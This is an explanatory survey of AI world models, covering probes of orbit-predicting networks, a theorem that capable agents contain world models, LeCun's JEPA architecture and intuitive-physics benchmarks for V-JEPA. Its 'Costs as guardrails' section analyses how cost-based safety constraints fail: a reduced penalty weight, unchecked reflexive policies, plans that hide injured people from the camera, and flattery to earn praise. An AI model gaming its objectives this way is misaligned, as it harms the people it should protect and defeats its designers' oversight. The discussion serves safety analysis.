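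Two of Liu and colleagues' three changes require little knowledge of physics. Engineers can assume that space is continuous without knowing anything about gravity, and adding noise is a general technique. The third change, limiting the network to two positions, builds in the order of Newton's equation. Someone who did not know the equation could look for the shortest context that still predicts well. One position would fail because it does not show which way the planet is moving, and two would work. But they would have to value a short context over more accurate predictions.

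Two positions were also enough only because every star in Liu and colleagues' data had the same mass. In the original data the masses varied, and a network would need at least a third position to calculate how strongly the star bends the planet's path. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on knowing the physics in another way, since a researcher must already know to probe for a force. They did not test whether their Newtonian network learns new tasks more easily, so they have not shown that it has the advantage that made Newton's law important.

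Earlier researchers had used a neural network to recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, but Vafa and colleagues note that the network had Newton's laws of motion built in. Vafa told MIT that their question about such networks was only "have they done it so far?", and the team makes no claim about what the networks could ever learn.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested whether such changes help with a new task. They kept the 7,000 bins, trained transformers on single-planet orbits, and fine-tuned them with 25 labelled forces per orbit. They then measured how closely the direction of the predicted forces matched the true direction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. Ordinary next-token training scored 0.34. Using positions relative to the star and adding an objective about how the network's internal representation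 of a planet changes over time raised this to 0.54. These figures come from a single training run for each version and vary widely between orbits. Adding a training signal based on the force law itself, which requires the most knowledge of physics, lowered the score to 0.09.

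## A theorem that capable agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a system that chooses actions is good enough at reaching goals, its choices encode a world model in the strong sense, one that gives the effects of actions. The proof applies whatever the system's design or training, whereas in the experiments described so far, researchers looked for a world model inside a network they had trained.

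### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a *controlled Markov process* with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P, which does not depend on anything that happened earlier. The agent always sees the exact state, and every state must be reachable from every other. A room with a breakable glass in it would not meet this last condition, because a broken glass stays broken.

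A goal is a condition that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, or into a choice between sequences, and the *depth* n of a goal is the number of goals in its longest sequence. "Fetch the tumbler, then fill it, then bring it to the table" has a depth of three.

The agent is a *policy*, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, without any randomness. It need not be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

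P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds),

so δ = 0.2 means that it succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent.

From the policy of such an agent, one can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The estimate improves as the goals get longer or the agent gets better. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. But an agent need not learn about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.014 even with δ = 0, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

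### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose that a robot has a 0.7 probability of getting hold of the tumbler each time it tries. It can meet the goal in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then succeed in at most k of ten attempts, or raise its right arm and then succeed in more than k of ten. The robot cannot influence whether an attempt succeeds, so the only decision that matters is which arm to raise.

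| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | right arm |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | right arm |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | left arm |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | left arm |

A perfect agent switches arms at k = 7. Richens and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.65. Their proof of the general bound uses 7/10, which happens to be exactly right here. A switch at 7 shows only that the probability lies between about 0.645 and 0.741, and the theorem guarantees a looser bound of ±0.145. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, because each attempt takes two steps, getting into position and then getting the specified outcome, and the opening move adds one.

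An imperfect agent must also switch at 7 if δ is below about 0.38. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6 or 8 instead.

Longer goals require more exact knowledge. A robot that acts as if the probability were 0.65 still makes the right choice for every k when there are ten attempts. With 1,000 attempts and k = 675, however, it raises its left arm to bet on at most 675 successes, an outcome with a probability of only about 4.5%.

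Repeating these questions for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers all the transition probabilities, which are enough to simulate the environment. The proof uses only these either-or goals, so the agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal of the same depth.

### Agents that broke the assumption

A real agent might do very well at most goals but fail completely at a few. Its worst-case δ would then be 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, and all of them failed completely at some goals.

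A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered the probabilities fairly well. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%. It did not keep falling this way when the same agent was asked about longer goals. For the most experienced agents, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and then stopped falling, presumably because the algorithm had recovered the agent's own slightly wrong model.

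The researchers built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The algorithm used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that the extraction works under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. It does not show that agents built without a model acquire one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later proved a version of the theorem for average performance. The average error in the recovered probabilities is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is now the number of attempts, plus a term proportional to the agent's average shortfall. A few goals that the agent has no hope of achieving therefore no longer make the guarantee useless.

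### Why agents that look one step ahead are exempt

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To have the tumbler in its hand at the next step, the robot only has to know that grasping is more likely to work than its other actions. Grasping is the right choice whether it works 70% of the time or 20%, as long as every other action works less often.

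In an environment used in the proof, every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so an optimal choice cannot reveal them. But when a goal has many steps, the right choice can depend on how often something happens. For a similar reason, the tests on taxi routes had to cover several turns ahead.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model is much older. A regulator is a device, such as a thermostat, that keeps something steady. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) announced a proof that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" has the same structure as the system it regulates.

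According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this set of responses a model, but the response could be the same in every state. For example, a photographer can keep the light in a darkroom perfectly constant by never opening the shutters, without knowing anything about the weather.

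In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that the 1970 paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" of any he had seen in mathematics. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that even the word "every" in its title is wrong, because the proof excludes regulators that are more complex than necessary. The 2025 paper proves a version that covers every good regulator, but the model may be trivial. Li and colleagues, whose definition of a world model appears above, see little use for the 1970 theorem in studying neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

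The newer theorem avoids the darkroom problem by varying the goal. An agent that always raised its right arm would do well for small values of k and fail for large ones.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would always do at least half as well as the best possible agent, yet nothing about the tumbler could be learned from its choices.

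He also proved that the theorem holds when the agent cannot see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states and there is no time limit. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually make its ten attempts, without knowing that it has done so. Only its opening choice matters, and that choice still has to reflect the probability. As Cifuentes acknowledges, the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, because a blind agent can then be optimal without any knowledge of its environment.

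Nayebi uses tests that do refer to observations. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so it is generally impossible to recover the hidden transition probabilities from an agent's choices. But the agent's memory must distinguish situations that call for different actions. Suppose the robot faces a closed cupboard, and the tumbler is inside with probability 0.8 if the robot put it there earlier and 0.2 if it did not. If the robot's memory does not distinguish the two histories, any bet it makes will succeed half the time on average, when it could have succeeded 80% of the time. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also removes the explicit task description, so an agent has to rely on its own experience, and any information about the world must be in its memory.

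Nayebi shows that a perfect set of transition probabilities predicts what an action will do but not, in general, what a different action would have done on a particular occasion. If two grips each work 70% of the time, we cannot tell from these figures whether the second would have worked on the occasions when the first failed.

### How much competence is enough

The main objection to the theorem is that its premise is unrealistic. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if a policy without randomness or memory is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very long one, at which it does worse than the premise allows. The robot that acted on 0.65 shows how this can happen, since its small mistake did no harm in ten attempts but was disastrous in 1,000. The theorem remains true for any particular depth. However, Richens and colleagues remark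 that even a high failure rate implies an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are long enough, and Lu and Wu's result means that no imperfect agent without randomness or memory could keep to a fixed failure rate at every length.

Lu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's model one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 positions, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had not. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. A drawback is that the check requires the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it.

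The either-or goals are also unusual, since few people want a robot to fail to pick up a tumbler at least three times out of ten. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers a more conventional agent that maximises a single reward. With n states and m actions, its optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, whereas the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent can therefore do one task perfectly with very little knowledge of its environment, and it needs more only to be competent across many goals.

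Most real agents are somewhere in between. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) proves that agents which reliably follow instructions given in language must contain partial world models, limited to the states and actions relevant to what users want.

### Consequences for model-free AI

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to him and conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. In AI research, however, a model-free method trains an agent without explicitly building a model of its environment. The theorem does not rule out such training, but implies that an agent trained this way will have learned the environment's transition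 probabilities if it is competent enough.

LeCun and Sutskever could both cite the theorem, because it shows that a general agent needs a world model but doesn't show whether the best way to get one is predicting text, predicting video or practising with a robot.

The agent's model does not have to be explicit either. The extraction algorithm would work just as well on a table listing the right first action for every goal. With realistic numbers of goals, such a table would be too large to store, so a capable agent probably has something more compact, but the theorem does not prove this. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

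They do not show that any current AI system meets their conditions either. The taxi network that failed after detours is not a counterexample, because reaching a destination is a goal of depth one, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. A fairer test would be to have the network travel through long sequences of places, starting from anywhere in the city.

The theorem also takes the list of states as given. A robot with a camera receives millions of pixel values and has to work out which facts about the room make up the state.

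## LeCun's objective-driven architecture

If a capable agent needs a world model anyway, engineers could build one in from the start. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a design in which a network learns, largely from video, to predict how the world changes, and another part of the system uses the predictions to choose actions. The position paper reports no experiments. In later lectures, LeCun called the approach objective-driven AI because the system's behaviour is supposed to follow from objectives its designers set.

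### Six modules and two kinds of cost

In LeCun's architecture, six modules would control a cart that carries parts across a factory floor. *Perception* converts the cart's camera images into an estimate of the current state, including the positions of the cart, the shelves and any people nearby. The *world model* fills in what the cameras miss and predicts the state that would follow a given action. The *cost* module rates a state with a single number, which is high for bad states. The *actor* searches for actions that keep this number low, and *short-term memory* stores states with their costs. The *configurator* adjusts the other five modules to the task, so that perception picks out pallets on one trip and doorways on the next.

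LeCun divides the cost of a state s into two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

The *intrinsic cost*, IC, is a weighted sum of terms that the designers fix and that learning cannot change. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for low energy reserves, excessive force and dangerous heat, and also social ones, such as a cost for human pain. The *trainable critic*, TC, predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later. To train it, the system takes a past state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost some time δ afterwards, and adjusts the critic to reduce

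‖IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖².

If a nearly empty battery has a high intrinsic cost, the critic may learn to assign a high cost to a half-empty one too when the cart is far from its charger.

### Reacting and planning

The system can act in two ways. In Mode-1, which LeCun compares to the fast "System 1" thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a network called a policy goes directly from the current state to an action, without predicting or evaluating anything. In Mode-2, the actor proposes a whole sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states they would lead to, one after another:

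s[t + 1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

The actor then looks for the action sequence with the lowest total cost, C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]). The system carries out only the first action and then plans again.

This is model-predictive control, the engineers' remedy for accumulated error described above, except that the system learns its world model and part of its cost. LeCun also wants every module to be differentiable, so that the system can calculate how a small change in any action would affect the total cost. It can then improve a plan through many small adjustments, much as training improves a network. To choose between separate options, such as left or right, it has to search in some other way.

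Suppose the cart starts at S, has to reach T, and should keep out of X:

```
.  .  .  .  .
S  .  X  .  T
```

At each step the cart can move one square or wait. The cost of a state is the number of squares still to go, plus a penalty w if the cart is on X. The actor plans six steps ahead.

| Plan | Cost after each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through X | 3, 2 + w, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 6 + w |
| Around X | 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 13 |
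| Stop in front of X | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 |

With w = 10, driving through X costs 16, so the cart goes around.

Suppose the cart is in front of X and plans only two steps ahead. Waiting costs 3 + 3 = 6, while the first two steps of the detour cost 4 + 3 = 7. The cart waits, and because it makes the same calculation every time, it never moves again. A good critic solves this by estimating the cost still to come after the plan ends, which is 10 from the square in front of X and 3 from the square above it. The totals become 16 for waiting and 10 for the detour, so the cart takes the detour.

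Planning is slow, and LeCun assumes a single world model that can work on only one task at a time. The system can therefore train its policy to imitate the actions that planning produced. After enough trips, the cart would steer around X without planning, as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking.

### Energy and the latent variable

LeCun describes prediction in terms of an *energy*, a number F(x, y) that is low when two inputs fit together and high when they don't. For example, x could be a video clip and y a possible continuation. The system only has to score y, not generate it, and can give many different continuations a low energy.

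One of LeCun's examples is a car approaching a fork in the road. Let the car's position after the fork be −1 on the left branch and +1 on the right. If drivers take each branch equally often, a network that has to make a single prediction minimizes its average squared error by predicting 0, which places the car between the two roads. In video prediction, the same averaging produces blurred frames.

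LeCun's remedy is a *latent variable* z, which stands for whatever x does not reveal, in this case which way the driver will turn. The network predicts −1 for z = 0 and +1 for z = 1. The energy is the error that remains with the best choice of z:

F(x, y) = min over z of D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)).

Here s_x and s_y are the representations two encoder networks compute from x and y, and D measures the distance between the actual and predicted representations. If D is the squared difference, both branches have energy 0, and the point between them has energy 1.

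This formula defines the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A video generator predicts every pixel of y, whereas a JEPA predicts only s_y, so its encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict accurately for long, such as the texture of a carpet, the leaves of a tree in the wind or the ripples on a pond. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and DeSegur, in *The Eighty-Year Argument*, estimates that a planner needs 10 or 20 of them. LeCun argued against pixel prediction again in a September 2026 lecture, which the headline of Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* summarises as calling it a false problem.

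Predicting representations does not prevent averaging, though. Without a latent variable, a JEPA trained on squared error would predict the average of the two representations. The argument against predicting pixels also doesn't work as well against language models, because a language model can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each without averaging them. Litman (2026) also notes in *The Annotated JEPA* that LeCun regards language as already compressed, so a model that predicts tokens has less irrelevant detail to predict.

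Information that is easy to predict also isn't always important. For example, the pattern of the floor tiles is very predictable, while a person stepping out from behind a shelf is not. LeCun acknowledges that the design of the encoders and the predictor implicitly determines which information the network keeps. He suggests also training the network to predict quantities known to matter for the task, but someone must then know what those quantities are, as with the force in the planetary-orbit experiments.

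### Collapse

Training a JEPA only to predict well has a trivial solution, called *collapse*, in which both encoders output the same numbers for every input. The prediction is then always perfect and every pair has zero energy. A network that predicts pixels cannot fail in this way, because it cannot change the pixels it has to predict.

The latent variable can cause a similar failure. In the fork example, if z could be any number, the predictor could copy z to its output. Setting z = 0 would then give zero energy to a car between the two roads. LeCun proposes limiting how much information z can carry, for instance by allowing only a few values or by adding noise.

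Several methods can stop the encoders from collapsing. *Contrastive* methods also train on mismatched pairs, such as a clip and the continuation of a different clip, and raise the energy of those pairs. LeCun objects that the number of mismatched pairs needed may grow exponentially with the size of the representation. He prefers *regularised* methods, which constrain the representations themselves. VICReg (2021) does this with two penalties calculated over a batch of examples. One applies when any component of the representation varies too little across the batch. The other applies when components are correlated. Without it, every component could encode the same thing, such as the cart's speed, and the rest of the scene would be lost.

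The first large JEPAs instead made one encoder a slowly updated copy of the other and did not pass the training signal through it. This works in practice, although constant representations would still give a perfect score. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in November 2025, returns to regularisation and pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in every direction. The penalty rules out collapse because constant representations have no spread.

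### Plans at several levels

A driver can predict the car's exact path for a few seconds but not for half an hour, because the path depends on traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars. The driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive. LeCun therefore proposes a *hierarchical* JEPA, in which one network makes detailed short-term predictions and a second uses the first network's representations to make less detailed predictions further ahead.

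Planning would start at the upper level, where a plan for getting to work might be to drive to the station and catch a train. The system can't carry out these steps directly, so each becomes a condition for the lower level to meet and a cost in that level's own planning. With more levels, driving to the station would break down into leaving the house and starting the car, and eventually into individual movements.

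Planning at two levels could make the search much smaller. If a latent variable has two possible values at every step, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible futures after 20 steps. If the plan is divided into four stages of five steps, there are 2⁴ = 16 futures at the upper level and 2⁵ = 32 within each stage, or 144 in all. But this assumes that the system can plan each stage separately, and someone has to find stages that allow it. Using fewer steps also limits the accumulation of errors, provided that one long prediction is more reliable than the chain of short ones it replaces.

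### What exists so far

Researchers have built JEPAs for images and video and, more recently, JEPAs that predict the effects of actions and use those predictions to plan. The most important, V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, are discussed below. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) combined both modes in one network, which can either output an action directly or use its world model to compare sampled actions. On tasks that involve contact with objects, it succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs. On long tasks, the success rate rose from 10.9% to only 46.2%.

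The upper parts of the design are much less developed. DeSegur wrote in 2026 that nobody had built the hierarchical JEPA, and that intrinsic drives such as curiosity were also missing. LeWorldModel's only cost function is the distance between the predicted state and a picture of the goal. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and does not explain how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

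He also leaves open how much of a world model a system can learn by watching, and how much it must learn by moving around or acting. The taxi results suggest that the way a system learns matters, because the networks trained only on efficient routes could not handle a detour.

### The dispute over priority

The 2022 paper states that almost all of its ideas are older and claims none as its own. Engineers planned with hand-written predictive models long before anyone trained a neural network to make the predictions. In 1990, as DeSegur recounts, Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow trained one network to predict how a truck moves and then used it to train a second network to back the truck up. In the same year, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* described two recurrent neural networks, one a model of the environment and the other a controller.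 In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* described an agent trained entirely inside a simulation generated by its own world model. The policy it learned there also worked in the actual environment. LeCun's paper cites this work.

Schmidhuber says his February 1990 report was the first to use the term "world model" for a predictive neural network. He also says that JEPA is "essentially identical" to Predictability Maximization, or PMAX, a method he and Daniel Prelinger developed in 1992. LeCun replied in 2022 that several other researchers had used neural networks as world models before Schmidhuber. In April 2026 he wrote, "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen." Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* records LeCun joking on another occasion that he had invented everything because he had written f(x)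 = 0 at school.

Schmidhuber's claim about PMAX is the stronger of the two. PMAX trains two networks, each with its own input, so that their outputs match, and adds a loss term that makes each network's outputs differ from one input to the next. One version of this term depends on variance, as does one of the penalties in VICReg. LeCun's paper lists, among its possible original contributions, a family of training methods that make representations both informative and predictable. PMAX did that 30 years earlier, on a small scale, and according to DeSegur, neither LeCun's paper nor the main later JEPA papers cite it. But PMAX learned to classify its inputs. It had no hierarchy and did not plan actions, which are the parts of LeCun's proposal that remain largely unbuilt.

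### Costs as guardrails

LeCun argues that objective-driven systems would be controllable and safe by design, because they can only do what minimises their costs, and some of those costs would act as guardrails. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the intrinsic cost would include the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints". Such a system has an advantage over a language model, whose training only makes unwanted behaviour less likely. The cart's designers can read its costs, see which plans it rejected, and add a new forbidden zone without retraining the world model.

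The same cart shows how such a guardrail can fail. With w = 5 instead of 10, driving through X has a total cost of 11, less than the 13 for going around, so the cart drives through. A penalty prevents an action only if it is larger than anything a plan could save by taking that action. In LeCun's equations, the designers fix each term of the intrinsic cost, but the configurator sets the weights, and halving the penalty's weight would be enough to send the cart through X. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the guardrails hard to control, but he allows simple changes to the weights.

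The guardrails also apply only when the system plans. In Mode-1, it acts without using the cost to choose its actions. A policy that has learned to imitate safe plans will probably act safely in familiar situations, but nothing checks its actions in new ones.

Even in Mode-2, the cost applies to predicted states. If the encoder has left out the person behind the shelf, no cost term can account for that person. Because the actor searches for plans with a low predicted cost, it will tend to find plans whose dangers the world model has missed.

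Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a more basic objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem with the intrinsic cost, which he compares to innate drives in humans. "Keep off this square" is easy to write as a formula, but LeCun also proposes a cost for human pain and a reward for praise, and he doesn't explain how to compute either from a list of activations. If the pain term measured cries and grimaces, a plan that kept injured people out of the camera's view would score as well as one that kept people safe, and a system rewarded for praise could resort to flattery.

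Byrnes argues that training the critic does not solve this problem. At best, the critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost, including any mistakes in it. In unfamiliar situations it may fail to predict even that, and plans with distant consequences depend on it most. The cart could not plan more than two steps ahead without its critic, and a system that runs a factory would need one far more.

One reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might address these problems, so it defends a different design from the one LeCun published. LeCun himself sees AI safety as an engineering problem, like aircraft safety, that engineers will solve by refining real systems. That is plausible for a factory cart, which people can test thoroughly and switch off, but less reassuring for the more intelligent systems he hopes to build, because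 they would find plans that their testers had not thought of. There is also hardly any evidence yet, since a system whose only objective is to match a goal picture has no guardrails to test.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and now works on the design at AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, where he is executive chairman. The company's stated aim is to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, which Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes as a bet against large language models. At a machine-learning conference in July, AMI's Pascale Fung argued that JEPAs have a structural advantage over world models that generate images, as Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁* reports.

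AMI has worked with partners to explore uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report from September. Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president for world models, said then that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss its product plans. AMI had not announced a product, so outsiders could judge its approach only by the published research on JEPAs.

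## V-JEPA and intuitive physics learned from video

V-JEPA is the first large JEPA for video. Meta researchers, including LeCun, introduced it in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) and evaluated it mainly on recognising actions and objects. Later experiments tested whether it had also learned intuitive physics, for example, that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a screen.

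### How V-JEPA learns

V-JEPA trains on clips of about three seconds, cut into small patches 16 pixels square and two frames deep. The training program hides large blocks of each clip, usually for its whole length. An *encoder* turns the visible patches into representations, and a second network, the *predictor*, uses these to estimate the representations of the hidden patches. Training reduces the difference

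‖P(E(visible patches)) − Ē(full clip)‖₁,

added up over the hidden patches. E is the encoder and P the predictor. Ē is the slowly updated copy of the encoder mentioned above, which receives the full clip and supplies the targets. After each step, it moves a little towards E, at first by 0.2% of the difference between them. If a ball rolls through a hidden block, the predictor has to estimate how the encoder would have represented it there.

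The slow copy is meant to prevent collapse, but it is not essential. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a target network to predict pixels, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict the first one's representations. This worked very well on standard video benchmarks, so pixel prediction, the method LeCun rejects, can produce a network that provides good targets.

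### Surprise in infants and networks

Infants cannot report what they expect, so psychologists show them two similar events, one impossible, and measure how long they look at each. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen lifts, the ball is either there or gone. Longer looking at the impossible event suggests that it violated an expectation. Researchers using this *violation-of-expectation* method found in 1985 that five-month-old infants expect hidden objects to persist.

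In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied the method to V-JEPA. They gave it the first frames of a video, had it predict the representations of the next ones, and compared its predictions with the representations of the actual frames. The prediction error is the network's "surprise". The network is correct on a pair of videos if its average surprise is higher for the impossible one, so guessing scores 50%.

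V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes; 66% on GRASP, which covers more physical principles; and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed objects. Garrido and colleagues compared it with VideoMAEv2, a similar network that predicts pixels, and with two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three scored little better than untrained networks. The language models had a different task, because they received both videos and had to name the impossible one. Gemini did not choose either video in 10–15% of cases, and these counted as errors.

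V-JEPA did well on permanence, continuity of movement and constancy of shape. On GRASP's test of whether objects fall without support, it averaged 98%, against 58% for untrained networks. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to handle objects to learn how they interact.

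The result did not depend much on the amount of data or the size of the network. Trained on only 128 hours of unique video, shown repeatedly, V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. A version with 115 million parameters scored over 85%. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the score by only about five points. The kind of video mattered more. Training on tutorials worked best, while training only on short clips of hand movements left the network near chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics does not require innate "core knowledge" of objects, as some psychologists believe it does in humans. The experiment shows that one kind of network can pass these tests without such knowledge, but it does not show how infants do it.

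### Photorealistic scenes and moving cameras

On the private IntPhys test set, the largest V-JEPA got about 0.1% of pairs wrong, compared with 19% for people recruited online. People did better than V-JEPA on a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2*. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built it with a video-game engine, making 1,416 photorealistic videos of about ten seconds each. In every video, an obstacle hides part of the scene or the camera turns away, and this lasts longer than in earlier benchmarks.

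The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path and either changes course or continues straight. If a brick is in the way, the ball must change course; otherwise it must continue straight. Each movement is possible in one video and impossible in another, so the ball's movement alone does not show whether a video is physically possible.

| System | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
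|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | representations | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | representations | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | compressed video | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | text | 55.8% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | | | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The models' scores on the main set are the best of several runs, which raises them. The human scores are based on majority votes of three people, which raises them too. The gap is still about 40 points. The people tested on the realistic scenes did better than the online recruits had done on the simple ones, whereas V-JEPA lost almost all its advantage over guessing.

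The table also weakens the case for predicting representations. Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, predicts a compressed form of video from which it can rebuild the pixels, and Bordes and colleagues class it as a pixel predictor. It scored 85% on IntPhys, close to V-JEPA 2. VideoMAEv2's low score in the earlier comparison may therefore be due more to that particular network than to pixel prediction.

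One explanation for the low scores on IntPhys 2 is limited memory. V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time, so by the time a hidden object reappears, the frames that showed it may no longer be in its input. But the networks also did badly when the camera stood still.

More video does not seem to be enough to teach a model intuitive physics. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three small children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 54% for a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials and 52% for V-JEPA 2, which was trained on over a million hours. This counts against LeCun's comparison of the bytes a child takes in with the bytes a model is trained on, because thousands of times as much video made no visible difference. Su and colleagues suspect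 that children also learn from the effects of their own movements, which the recordings do not include.

Scores had risen only modestly by June 2026. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes to classify IntPhys 2 videos from networks' activations, with scores of roughly 55% to 68%. Video generators did about as well as V-JEPA 2.

### What surprise measures

A network could score well on IntPhys because it represents a ball as an object that persists, or because it has learned that images usually change smoothly. In the second case, a ball vanishing in plain view would produce a large error just as a flicker would. Events behind a screen are a better test because there is no abrupt change to see. On the private test set, the largest V-JEPA was wrong on fewer than 1% of the pairs with hidden events too, which favours the first explanation. But when it had to judge videos one at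 a time, its error rate for object permanence was 28% with a screen and 8% without.

The differences in surprise are also small. For permanence, the average was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Because the two videos in a pair are otherwise identical, even this difference is informative, but it could come from anywhere in the picture. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marked where and when each violation becomes visible and measured surprise only there. It tested a small V-JEPA trained on children's head-camera video. Early in training, when the network did no better than guessing, the result for the marked region differed from the result for the whole video in 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the network was right for the whole video but wrong for the marked region. By the end of training, the two results agreed in about 89% of pairs.

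Xu and Cai also found a pair of videos for which three networks had a larger error at the critical spot in the *possible* video. They suspect this is because an object was moving there, while nothing moved in the impossible video. Moving objects are harder to predict than an empty floor, whether or not they obey the laws of physics. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, saw the same tendency in videos of objects impossibly leaving a closed hand. V-JEPA 2's surprise followed the amount of motion and never peaked at the moment people found surprising.

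*LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a small JEPA whose surprise rises when an object teleports. But *Two Actions from One State* (2026) reports that in one simulated environment, a teleport raised the model's surprise only 1.3 times as much as a change of colour did.

Xie and Alanwar then tested more directly whether V-JEPA 2 tracks a hidden object. They drew a ball moving across a textured background, hid the strip along its path, and had the predictor fill in the strip. They compared its prediction with the encoder's representations of two versions of the scene, one with the ball still in the strip and one where it had vanished.

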